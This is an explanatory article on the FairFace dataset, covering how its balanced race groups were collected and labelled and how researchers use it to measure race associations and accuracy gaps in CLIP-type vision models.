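# FairFace as a balanced face dataset for testing race bias in vision models

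## What it means to test a vision model with balanced faces

Researchers test vision models for race bias using collections of face photographs in which each race group appears about equally often. A typical test uses a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The researchers give it the words "a photo of a surgeon" and many thousands of closely cropped faces, with no operating theatre or name badge in view. They then count how many of the 100 highest-scoring faces come from each race group. If the model does not link surgeons with any race, each group should appear about as often as it does in the collection.

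Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, ran this test on four models. On average, the top 100 faces for "Photo of a surgeon" included 32.5 Indian faces, 17.5 Latino, 13.5 Southeast Asian, 12.75 White, 11.5 East Asian, 6.75 Black and 5.5 Middle Eastern. An even split would give each group about 14, so Indian faces appeared more than twice as often as that, and Middle Eastern faces less than half as often.

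The faces came from *FairFace*, a public dataset of 108,501 photographs that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) introduced at the University of California, Los Angeles. They took most of the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and chose them so that the seven racial groups, as perceived by annotators, appear in roughly equal numbers.

In the surgeon test, FairFace serves as a probe set, a fixed collection of images that researchers show to a trained model to see how it responds. The model does not learn from these images.

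### How a model scores a face against a word

All four models in the surgeon test belong to the CLIP family, which takes its name from a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into another list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding, and it usually has several hundred entries. Since the two lists are equally long, they can both stand for arrows in one space, and the angle between the arrows can serve as a measure of how well picture and phrase match. The score is the cosine similarity:

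$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if each arrow had only two entries, a face at (3, 4) and a phrase at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

The embeddings are useless before training. OpenAI collected 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text, and trained both encoders together on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The model computes the similarity of every image in a batch with every text, which gives over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are genuine pairs. For each image, a formula converts its similarities with all the texts into probabilities, and the training error grows as the probability of the true text shrinks. The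 same calculation is done for each text across all the images. This method, called contrastive training, adjusts both encoders to reduce the error, which moves the embeddings of genuine pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The model learns only from which text accompanied which image, without being given definitions of concepts such as "surgeon".

This is enough to explain how a model could come to associate the word "surgeon" with a race. Training moves the word's embedding towards whatever its accompanying pictures have in common, which will mostly be gowns, masks and lamps but can also include facial features. Web collections contain many such regularities. For example, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) found that the dataset disproportionately links men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related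 content. When a picture has no gown or lamp, the model's score for "surgeon" depends mostly on the face.

A CLIP-type model also has no way to return "no match" in a ranking test. Every pairing of a face with a phrase has a cosine similarity, so there is always a top 100, even if the best face and the thousandth-best have nearly the same score. A lopsided top 100 therefore shows which faces rank highest but gives much less information about how much higher they score.

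Researchers usually build models that write text about an image by joining an already trained image encoder to a language model, then training the combination on tasks such as captioning and answering questions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) follows this approach in its own experiments. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) tested such models on FairFace in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*. They showed the models one face at a time, had them pick an occupation from a list of 32, and counted the answers for each group.

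### Accuracy and association

"Race bias" in a vision model can mean that the model makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, or that it associates some groups with particular roles, such as surgeon or thief. A model can have either problem without the other, and the two require different measurements.

Accuracy requires a right answer to compare with. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing a system's performance separately for each group and reporting it that way. This was also what FairFace was for. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted classifiers whose accuracy does not depend on race or gender, which in symbols comes to

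$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=j) = P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=k)$$

for any two groups j and k. Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the true one and A is the person's group. When they tried commercial gender classifiers on FairFace images in August 2019, several fell well short. Face++, for example, gave the right gender for 95.9% of White men, 80.5% of Black women and 77.0% of Indian women.

Association has no Y in it. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define a model's association bias as

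$$\max_{k,\,r}\; \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k=1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k=0]\,\bigr|$$

where f_r(x) is the model's score for label r on image x, and s_k is 1 for people in group k and 0 for everybody else. In words: take the average score for "surgeon" among people in the group, subtract the average among people outside it, and find the label and group for which the gap is widest. Whether anyone in the pictures is a surgeon never enters into it. For FairFace it could not, because the dataset has no record of people's jobs. A model that ranks a given face high for "surgeon" has not made a mistake that anyone could check.

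Testing CLIP only on gender accuracy would have missed a large difference in how it applied crime-related labels to faces of different races. Radford and colleagues found that it identified gender correctly for 98.0% of Indian faces and 96.6% of East Asian faces. When they included crime-related labels such as "thief" among the choices, the model assigned one of them to 24.4% of the Indian faces and 1.3% of the East Asian faces.

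The reverse also happens. *SigLIP 2* presents a newer family of CLIP-type models, whose developers filtered the training data to weaken its links with gender. They measured how far a model leans towards "men" or "women" when shown a picture of an unrelated object, such as a car. This lean fell from 35.5% in the old version to 7.3% in a new model of the same size. The developers also tested how well the models recognised objects from different regions and from households at different income levels, and saw little or no benefit from the new version. The experiment concerns gender and objects rather than race and faces, but it is fairly direct evidence that reducing biased associations need not reduce accuracy gaps.

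In association tests, Siddiqui and colleagues treat one-seventh for each of FairFace's seven races as the ideal result. *CLIP the Bias* supports an even split with a principle of indifference, which says that a model should not favour a group when the image holds no relevant evidence about it. (The same paper leaves the target proportions open in its definition of representation bias, which concerns how often a model favours a group overall, because the right target may depend on the use.) The even split is therefore a standard for the model's behaviour and does not imply that the world's surgeons, for example, divide evenly by race. A skewed top 100 might still reflect a skewed profession, but this can't explain all the results. For "occupational therapist", the four models put four different races first, and at most one of those can be the largest group in the real profession.

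### Three things called balance

The word "balanced" causes a similar muddle, because it can apply at three different points:

- The probe set can be balanced, with equal numbers from each group among the faces that researchers show to the model.
- The training data can be balanced, with equal numbers from each group, or with each group appearing equally often alongside each label, among the examples the model learns from.
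- The output can be balanced, in the sense that the model treats the groups equally: they get similar scores for "surgeon" and similar shares of the top 100.

A balanced probe set can reveal bias because balanced input does not guarantee balanced output. CLIP's embeddings were fixed when training ended, so showing it equal numbers of Black, White and Indian faces does not change them. In the surgeon test, Indian faces made up about a seventh of the pool but about a third of the top 100.

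It is easy to confuse testing a model on FairFace with training one on it, because researchers have used the dataset for both. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on photographs from other sources. Its gender accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White faces. Those small gaps were a result of training on the dataset. Siddiqui and colleagues blur the distinction a little when they write that models "trained or evaluated with FairFace" achieve more consistent accuracy across groups, since evaluating a model does not change it.

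Unlike balanced test data, balanced training data affects the model itself, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers still amplified gender associations after training on data in which each label occurred equally often with men and with women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who trained over 150 models, concluded that balancing the data helps but is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream".

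### Why equal groups help at all

A balanced probe set is worth building mainly because it makes the results easier to read and more precise, though it cannot make a model fair.

Kärkkäinen and Joo cite a finding that faces with lighter skin make up around 80% of most large face datasets. Suppose a probe set were 80% White and a model picked 100 faces as surgeons at random. About 80 of them would be White, which would look like a strong association when there was none. With seven groups of equal size, each group should supply about 14 of the top 100 unless the model's scores differ between groups. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take FairFace's groups to be equal in size, so they interpret each group's share of the top 100 without correcting for how common that group is in the dataset.

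Random choice would not give exactly 14 every time. The standard deviation for one group's count is about 3.5, so most counts would fall between 7 and 21. In the surgeon test, the Indian average of 32.5 faces is far above that range, the Black and Middle Eastern averages are just below it, and the Latino average of 17.5 is within it.

A researcher with an unequal probe set could get the same reading by dividing each group's share of the results by its share of the pool. What no division can repair is a shortage of faces. Suppose a model attaches some label to 10% of the faces in a group, and a researcher estimates that rate from a sample of n faces. The typical error is

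$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

In a test set of 7,000 faces, seven equal groups of 1,000 each have an error of about 0.9 percentage points. If one group instead has 5,600 faces and the other six have about 233 each, the error falls to 0.4 points for the large group but rises to 2.0 for each small one. Comparing the large group with a small one is then less precise than comparing two groups of 1,000, because the small group's error dominates and the extra faces in the large group do little to offset it.

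Reporting a small group with a wide margin of error is better than not reporting it separately, but *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators tend to leave small groups out or merge them into a catch-all such as "other". Face datasets have also left out or merged groups. According to Kärkkäinen and Joo, FairFace was the first large set of everyday face photographs to include Latino and Middle Eastern people and to separate East Asian from Southeast Asian. Without those categories, the low Middle Eastern count in the surgeon test would have been hidden in the count for a larger group.

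A dataset balanced on race alone can still have unequal numbers, and too few faces, for combinations such as Indian women or Black men over 60. For their test of commercial services, Kärkkäinen and Joo drew a sample of 7,476 adult faces with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group. Seven races, two genders and six age bands make 84 combinations, with 89 faces in each. Desai and colleagues balanced their sample on race and gender together and, to save computing costs, used only 30 faces per combination. Estimates from groups this small are imprecise even when the groups are equal. If a model gives a label to one face in ten, that is three of the 30 faces, and the typical error in that rate is over five percentage points.

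## How FairFace was collected and labelled

Kärkkäinen and Joo posted FairFace as a preprint in August 2019 and presented it in 2021 at WACV, a computer vision conference. They built it because public face datasets at the time showed mostly White people.

The imbalance arose largely because many researchers collected photographs from newspapers, Wikipedia or web searches, where White people appear more often. CelebA, for example, has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and LFWA+ has about 13,000 newspaper photographs. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) compared seven prominent datasets and found that lighter-skinned faces dominate most of them. Kärkkäinen and Joo then did their own count by race, using a dataset's race labels if it had any and otherwise labelling 3,000 random faces from it. Most of the datasets leaned heavily towards White faces, though men made up 40% to 60% of most of them.

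Photographs of famous people have other problems. Politicians may be older than most people, actors may be better looking, and professional photographers usually take their pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted ordinary photographs of ordinary people, and they thought that searching the web for phrases such as "Asian boy", as some researchers had done, would return stereotypical faces or more celebrities.

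### Sampling faces by country

Their main source was YFCC-100M, a public collection of about 100 million photographs and videos from Flickr. They also took some images from Twitter, online newspapers and the web. A random sample of Flickr would have been mostly White again, so they enlarged the dataset in stages:

1. They detected and labelled 7,125 faces from random photographs in the whole collection, ignoring where people had taken them.
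2. From these labels they estimated the racial composition of the faces from each country.
3. They adjusted how many images they took from each country, so that White faces would not dominate.
4. Once they had enough White faces from the United States and Europe, they stopped sampling there.

The country estimates greatly reduce the number of faces that need labelling. If 60% of the faces from one country and 2% of the faces from another look Southeast Asian to annotators, finding 600 Southeast Asian faces would take about 1,000 faces from the first country or about 30,000 from the second. But this method also makes race correlate with location. Later additions of Black or Indian faces came from outside the United States and Europe, so backgrounds, clothing and cameras may also differ between the race groups.

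Kärkkäinen and Joo kept detected faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, a lower limit than in other datasets. They found that race, gender and age were still recognisable at that size, and expected the poorer images to make classifiers more robust.

### Seven race groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's race categories, which they list as White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They divided Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and separated Middle Eastern from White, because in their view these groups "look clearly distinct". They found very few Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so they dropped both categories.

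Latino is the oddest of the seven race categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, and they acknowledge that Latino is often considered an ethnicity. They treat it as a race because they think people can judge it from a face. But they note that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. An annotator who saw that person's face would probably choose one of the Asian categories. In the preprint, they also acknowledge that race "is not a discrete concept", a remark missing from the 2021 version.

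The preprint's own results cast some doubt on whether the groups look "clearly distinct". It reports tests of a FairFace-trained classifier on photographs from Twitter, news media and a collection of protest images, which crowd workers had also labelled. On average, the classifier agreed with the workers on 92.8% of White faces, 37.6% of Southeast Asian faces and 24.7% of Latino faces. Random guessing among seven groups would give about 14%. Poor images can't explain the Latino result, because the same classifier got the gender of Latino faces right 97.1% of the time. With East and Southeast Asian merged into one category, its race accuracy for Asian faces was 88.3%, so it could usually recognise a face as Asian but had trouble telling the two groups apart. A better classifier might distinguish the groups more accurately.

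Radford and colleagues, who used FairFace to test CLIP, objected more broadly that classifying people by race and gender has inherent problems. They also wrote that FairFace still leaves out some large demographic groups entirely, "effectively erasing such categories". They used its seven race and two gender categories anyway so that their results could be compared with earlier work.

This objection is awkward for Kärkkäinen and Joo, who call the absence of Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people from earlier datasets "a strong form of discrimination". The same argument applies to Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Their defence is that they could not find enough faces, and that they set out to "mitigate, not entirely solve" the shortcomings of existing data. A handful of faces would not have supported a reliable test anyway, but a test on FairFace still cannot show how a model treats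 Native Americans. People of mixed ancestry have no category of their own either, since each face gets one race label.

### Why race and not skin colour

Kärkkäinen and Joo could have avoided some of these problems by sorting faces by skin colour. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had done so in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. According to *Diversity in Faces*, a dermatologist supplied the labels, using a scale of six skin types. Software can also estimate skin colour from the pixels, so that nobody has to judge a person's race.

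Skin colour in a photograph depends heavily on the light, which is fairly even in official portraits but not in Flickr photographs. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of 16,256 labelled images, includes two pictures of Barack Obama in which the lighting gives him different skin tones. The paper cites this in support of its decision to label ethnicity. A person's skin colour can also change over time, and it varies a great deal within one race group.

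Another reason, which Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the most important, was that skin colour varies along a single dimension, from light to dark, while race as people perceive it involves many features. They measured the skin colour of FairFace's groups with the Individual Typology Angle, a score that software computes from the colour values of the skin in an image. They could not tell East Asian from White faces by this score. A test based on skin colour alone would therefore miss any difference in how a model treats those two groups.

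I think this is best read as an argument against relying on skin colour alone.

FairFace does not show that annotators can judge race reliably. Kärkkäinen and Joo concede that their labels depend on the annotators' subjective judgement, and they partly address this by also reporting some results by skin colour.

### Three workers per face

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three gave different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the image to three new workers and discarded it if those workers did not agree either.

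A vote of this kind removes some random mistakes. If each worker independently chooses a given label with probability p, the chance that at least two of three choose it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If 80% of workers would call a face Black, the chance that at least two of three do so is about 90%. If only 40% would call a face Latino, the chance is about 35%, so the vote makes labels more reliable for clear cases but does little for ambiguous ones. It also can't correct a mistake that most workers share, such as one based on a common stereotype of what Middle Eastern people look like.

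Since the labels were still noisy after the vote, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on them and ran it on the same dataset. Wherever the model's prediction differed from the label, they checked the image by hand. This is an efficient way to find careless errors, but a model trained on the workers' answers would tend to repeat any mistake they made consistently. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report how often the workers agreed or how many faces the vote removed. The discarded faces were presumably the hardest to classify, so the faces that remained in each group would look somewhat more typical of that group than those on Flickr.

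The labels therefore record perceived race, since nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which used FairFace to study unequal accuracy, uses terms such as "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" as a reminder of this. Perceived race is arguably more relevant for association tests, because a model given only a face has no information about how the person identifies either. It is a weaker basis for conclusions about how a model treats people who identify with a group but don't look typical of it.

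### Licences and consent

Kärkkäinen and Joo used only photographs with the "Attribution" and "Share Alike" types of Creative Commons licence, which allow commercial use and altered versions. These licences cover the use of the photographer's work, but they are not evidence that the people pictured agreed to appear in a dataset or to have strangers label their race, and the paper does not describe asking them.

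The project's repository offers FairFace under a plain Attribution licence, but Share Alike terms normally require altered versions to carry the same terms as the original. Attribution also requires crediting the photographer, but the records described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* have no field for a photographer's name. The card's section on personal and sensitive information is blank. The card is a fairly clear example of the "documentation debt" that Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) described across fairness research, where information about a dataset is missing or hard to find. Their survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, covered more than 200 datasets.

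The argument for labelling strangers by race is that researchers need to know the race of the faces, at least as others perceive it, to find out whether a system works worse for some groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo mention Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas, and Nikon cameras, which showed Asian users a message asking whether someone had blinked. But developers can also use race labels to train software that sorts people by race. Kärkkäinen and Joo released a race classifier with the dataset, although they note that most commercial providers had stopped offering such classifiers after incidents like these.

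### What the released files contain

The paper describes 108,501 images, but the public files contain 97,698, of which 86,744 are for training and 10,954 for validation. The paper does not explain the missing 10,803. The training, validation and missing images make up about 80%, 10% and 10% of the total, so the missing images may be a test set that Kärkkäinen and Joo kept private, but this is a guess.

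The table below combines counts of the released images from *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024). The last three columns cover training and validation images together, and "female" and "male" include children.

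| Perceived race | Training | Validation | Share of release | Female | Male |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 16,527 | 2,085 | 19.1% | 8,789 | 9,823 |
| Latino | 13,367 | 1,623 | 15.3% | 7,545 | 7,445 |
| East Asian | 12,287 | 1,550 | 14.2% | 6,914 | 6,923 |
| Indian | 12,319 | 1,516 | 14.2% | 6,672 | 7,163 |
| Black | 12,233 | 1,556 | 14.1% | 6,894 | 6,895 |
| Southeast Asian | 10,795 | 1,415 | 12.5% | 5,863 | 6,347 |
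| Middle Eastern | 9,216 | 1,209 | 10.7% | 3,243 | 7,182 |
| All | 86,744 | 10,954 | 100% | 45,920 | 51,778 |

If the full FairFace release were divided equally among its seven race groups, each would make up 14.3% of the faces. Four groups are close to that, but about 19% of the faces are White and 11% are Middle Eastern, a ratio of nearly 1.8 to 1. A researcher who needs equal groups should first draw the same number of faces from each.

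The Middle Eastern group is also the only one with a large gender imbalance. About 69% of its faces are male, compared with 49% to 53% in every other group. As a result, the release has three times as many White male faces as Middle Eastern female ones.

Age is much less even than race:

| Age group | Training | Validation | Share of release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–9 | 12,200 | 1,555 | 14.1% |
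| 10–19 | 9,103 | 1,181 | 10.5% |
| 20–39 | 44,848 | 5,630 | 51.7% |
| 40–59 | 16,972 | 2,149 | 19.6% |
| 60 and over | 3,621 | 439 | 4.2% |

AlDahoul and colleagues made these groups by merging the nine age bands in the original labels. Only 842 of the training images, or about 1%, show people over 70. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) examined 92 face datasets and found that, overall, they also under-represent older adults.

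The imbalance grows when race, gender and age are combined. Seven races, two genders and nine age bands make 126 combinations, each of which would have about 688 training images if the dataset were balanced across them. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) counted the images in each combination and found between 22 (Middle Eastern women over 70) and 2,972 (White women in their twenties). They capped each combination at 640 images for their own experiments, which reduced the imbalance without adding images to the small groups.

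FairFace is roughly balanced on race, and on gender within six of the seven races, but it is not balanced on age. The paper's title includes the phrase "Balanced Race, Gender, and Age", and its conclusion repeats the claim. The abstract is more accurate because it mentions only balance on race.

### Narrow and wide crops

Each image comes in two versions with different margins around the face. Kärkkäinen and Joo made both with dlib, a software library that finds, aligns and crops faces. Its padding setting controls the margin. According to a comment in Debian's *face_recognition.py*, an example program for dlib, a padding of 0.5 doubles the width of a close crop and a padding of 1 triples it. Padding therefore multiplies the width by 1 + 2 × its value.

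FairFace's narrow version has a padding of 0.25, which makes it 1.5 times as wide as a close crop of the face. The close crop fills about 44% of the picture, and the rest is mostly hair, ears, neck and a little background. The wide version has a padding of 1.25, which makes it 3.5 times as wide as the close crop. The close crop fills about 8% of this picture, leaving room for clothes, surroundings and sometimes other people. *MiVOLO* (2023), which presents a model for estimating age and gender, uses the wide version because it shows people's bodies.

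The choice of crop matters a great deal for an association test, because a model that links a wide crop with "doctor" may be responding to a white coat. The narrow crop removes most such clues, though it can still include a collar, a headscarf or a hat. It also enlarges small faces. The narrow images are 224 pixels wide, so a face that was 50 pixels wide on Flickr becomes roughly three times as wide and looks blurred.

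### The 2019 audit of commercial classifiers

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained their own classifier on the narrow crops and used the wide ones to audit four commercial services: Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Face API, IBM Watson Visual Recognition and Face++. On 13–16 August 2019 they sent each service 7,476 FairFace images and checked whether it identified the person's gender correctly. They left out people under 20, whose gender was often hard to determine from the picture.

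If the sample were balanced jointly on race, gender and age, it would need 89 faces for every combination of the three. The released files almost certainly do not have 89 Middle Eastern women over 70, since the training set has 22 and the validation set has 439 people of any race aged 60 or over. Either the audit included images outside the public release, or the sample was balanced on age overall but not within each combination of race and gender.

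The services differed in average accuracy and in how much their accuracy varied between groups. Amazon averaged 94.1% across the 14 race and gender groups, ranging from 90.1% for Black women to 98.7% for Latino men. IBM averaged 90.0%, but its accuracy was only 75.8% for Black women, compared with 96.6% for White men. Skin colour did not explain the whole pattern. Amazon and Microsoft, for instance, classified Indian faces more accurately than White faces, although the Indian faces in FairFace have darker skin on average.

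Microsoft's service had to detect a face before classifying it, and it found none in about 19% of the images. If those images count as errors, its average accuracy was 80.6%, the worst of the four. On the faces it detected, its average was 97.5%, the best of the four. It also missed some groups more often than others, detecting 88.6% of Indian women but 74.2% of Black men. Earlier audits had used clean portraits taken from the front, which may be why they had not reported this problem.

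These numbers describe services as they were in August 2019 and are no guide to current ones.

### The FairFace classifier

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network with 34 layers, on the narrow crops. Given a photograph, this classifier finds the faces and returns scores for race, gender and nine age bands. One version chooses among all seven races, and the other among White, Black, Asian and Indian. The classifier's agreement with human labels is low for Latino and Southeast Asian faces, so a count of "Latino" faces based on the seven-race version could be far off.

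Researchers also use this classifier to label computer-generated faces, as in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) and *Fairness is in the details* (2025). The classifier's guesses then decide which race each face counts as, so this use differs from showing FairFace's photographs to a model.

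## What happened when CLIP had to choose labels for FairFace images

Researchers began using FairFace to measure associations in 2021, when Radford and colleagues tested CLIP for harmful labels. For each face, CLIP had to pick one label from a list that mixed race and gender categories with terms related to crime and animals. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, repeated the results and named the version tested, ViT-L/14. The numbers describe only one model from 2021, but later researchers copied the test and then changed it as its problems became clear.

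### How forced choice works

The test used zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes that researchers name only in text. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between a face and each label on the list, then assigns the label with the highest similarity, even if none of them fits. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", it labels a picture of a horse as one or the other.

CLIP can also turn the similarities into probabilities. The similarities tend to lie close together, so the model first multiplies them by a number that it learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, use 100 in their version of the calculation, which is known as a softmax:

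$$p_j = \frac{e^{100\,c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100\,c_k}}$$

Here c_j is the face's cosine similarity with label j, and the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose the list has only two labels, and a face scores 0.26 for "teacher" and 0.25 for "farmer". The gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 1 after multiplication, so the probability of "teacher" is

$$\frac{e^{26}}{e^{26}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

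and "farmer" gets the other 0.27. Without the multiplier, the split would be 50.25% to 49.75%. A gap of 0.05 would give "teacher" more than 99%.

Small gaps matter because the actual differences between racial groups are small. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared FairFace images with flattering descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". The average similarity was 0.234 for Asian faces, 0.231 for White faces and 0.226 for Black faces.

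The multiplier doesn't affect which label scores highest, and the 2021 test counted only the highest-scoring label for each face. A narrow lead therefore counted as much as a wide one. If one label scores 0.26 and twenty others score 0.25, the leading label has a probability of only 12%, but the test still counts the face under that label.

### The 21 labels and the results

Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace images using 21 labels, which did not include "person" on its own. Fourteen labels paired each of FairFace's seven races with each of two genders. Of the rest, three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

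| Perceived race | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---:|---:|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Each face got only one label, so the two columns can be added together. In total, CLIP gave a harmful label to about 31% of Black faces, 30% of White faces and 32% of Indian faces, but only 1.3% of East Asian faces.

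CLIP gave non-human labels to Black faces most often, at nearly twice the rate for Indian faces, the next highest group. Radford and colleagues give a confidence interval of 12.6% to 16.4% for Black faces, so chance in the choice of images can't explain the difference. These errors repeat an old racist insult, and Google Photos had made the same kind of error years earlier.

Crime labels also differed by gender. CLIP gave one to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces.

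### Adding the word "child"

CLIP gave crime or non-human labels most often to the youngest faces. The rate was 35.0% for ages 3 to 9 and 29.5% for ages 10 to 19, compared with 13.9% for ages 30 to 39. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again, the rate fell to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9 and 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. It barely changed for ages 30 to 39, falling to 13.4%.

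The likely reason is that the fourteen race and gender labels described men and women. A four-year-old is a poor match for "Indian man", so "animal" could rank first even if it was only a mediocre match. Adding "child" gave the model a better option without changing how similar each face was to "animal" or "thief".

So the rate of harmful labels depends on the list as well as the model. Neither list gives the true rate, which makes it hard to say how strongly CLIP linked children with animals or crime. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any developer can write a list and that CLIP will always return some result. A developer who forgot to include "child" would have got a higher rate of harmful labels.

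### Why the White crime figure needs care

At face value, the table suggests that CLIP linked crime more strongly with White people than with Black people, but competition between labels could also explain the results.

In a separate test of race classification, scored only as White or non-White, zero-shot CLIP recognised just 58.3% of White faces as White, but 91.3% of other faces as non-White. The errors on White faces came from poor matching between those faces and the word "white", not from the image encoder. When Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, without using text labels, it recognised 93.4% of White faces.

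A weak race label makes it easier for a crime label to come first. Take two faces with invented scores:

| | Own race and gender label | "Criminal" | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| White man | 0.23 | 0.24 | Crime label |
| Black man | 0.27 | 0.25 | Race and gender label |

CLIP matches the Black man's face more strongly with "criminal", but only the White man's face counts towards the crime-label rate. If many faces had scores like these, that rate would be higher for White faces even though CLIP associated "criminal" more strongly with Black faces.

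This is an inference that Radford and colleagues do not suggest, and Agarwal and colleagues repeat the White figure without explaining it. But later work supports the premise that "white" was a weak label. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, gave a smaller version of CLIP the seven FairFace race labels plus a plain label, "a photo of a person". CLIP ranked the plain label first for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces and roughly 5% or less in each of the other five groups. Hausladen and colleagues compared the plain label with only the label for the face's own race, and CLIP preferred the plain label for 54% of White faces in FairFace and about 4% of Black and Asian faces.

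Wolfe and Caliskan connect this with "markedness", a linguistics term for people's tendency to mention features they consider unusual and omit those they consider normal. If people rarely write "white" in captions for pictures of White people, a model trained on captions gets few examples linking the word with such faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, found a related pattern with computer-blended faces, in which CLIP tended to give mixed-race faces the minority group's label rather than "White".

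A weak "white" label can't fully explain these results, though. To rank first, a crime label had to score higher than all fourteen race and gender labels, including "Latino" and "Middle Eastern", which might also fit some White faces fairly well. The explanation also does not seem to work for Indian faces, which got crime labels almost as often as White faces. In Wolfe and Caliskan's test, "a photo of a person" ranked first for less than 1.5% of Indian faces, which suggests that "Indian" was a strong label.

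### What happened when others repeated the test

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, ran the same 21 labels on FairFace's validation images. They complained that the original description lacked detail, particularly on whether the labels were single words or part of a sentence. They used the prompt "a photo of a ..." and a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16.

*DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing ways of building training data, repeated the test with two CLIP-type models it had trained. The first was trained on web images in which software had blurred the faces it detected. The second was also trained on images from other sources, with unblurred faces. This version of the test split the harmful labels into two lists, so crime labels no longer competed with animal labels.

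The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that received a crime label:

| Perceived race | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Blurred-face model | Mixed-source model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
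| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

The high White figure appeared again in two of the three reruns, which is consistent with a weak "white" label. The Indian figure is much less stable, dropping from 24.4% to 2.7% between two versions of CLIP. In the mixed-source model the order nearly reverses, with the two East and Southeast Asian groups at the top and White faces at the bottom. The results vary too much for the 2021 ranking of groups to represent CLIP-type models in general.

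The non-human result did not recur, with no group exceeding 0.2% in the rerun by Berg and colleagues or 0.1% in *DataComp*. This may reflect differences between the models, but the wording could also have contributed. When Berg and colleagues tried the labels without the surrounding sentence, accuracy fell considerably for all images. If Radford and colleagues used bare labels, that might have raised their rates of harmful labels, but this is a guess.

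Birhane and colleagues made a bigger change, replacing all the race and gender labels with a single label, "human being". They also used the Chicago Face Database instead of FairFace. It has photos of 597 people, taken under standard conditions with everyone in the same grey T-shirt, and the people stated their own race and gender.

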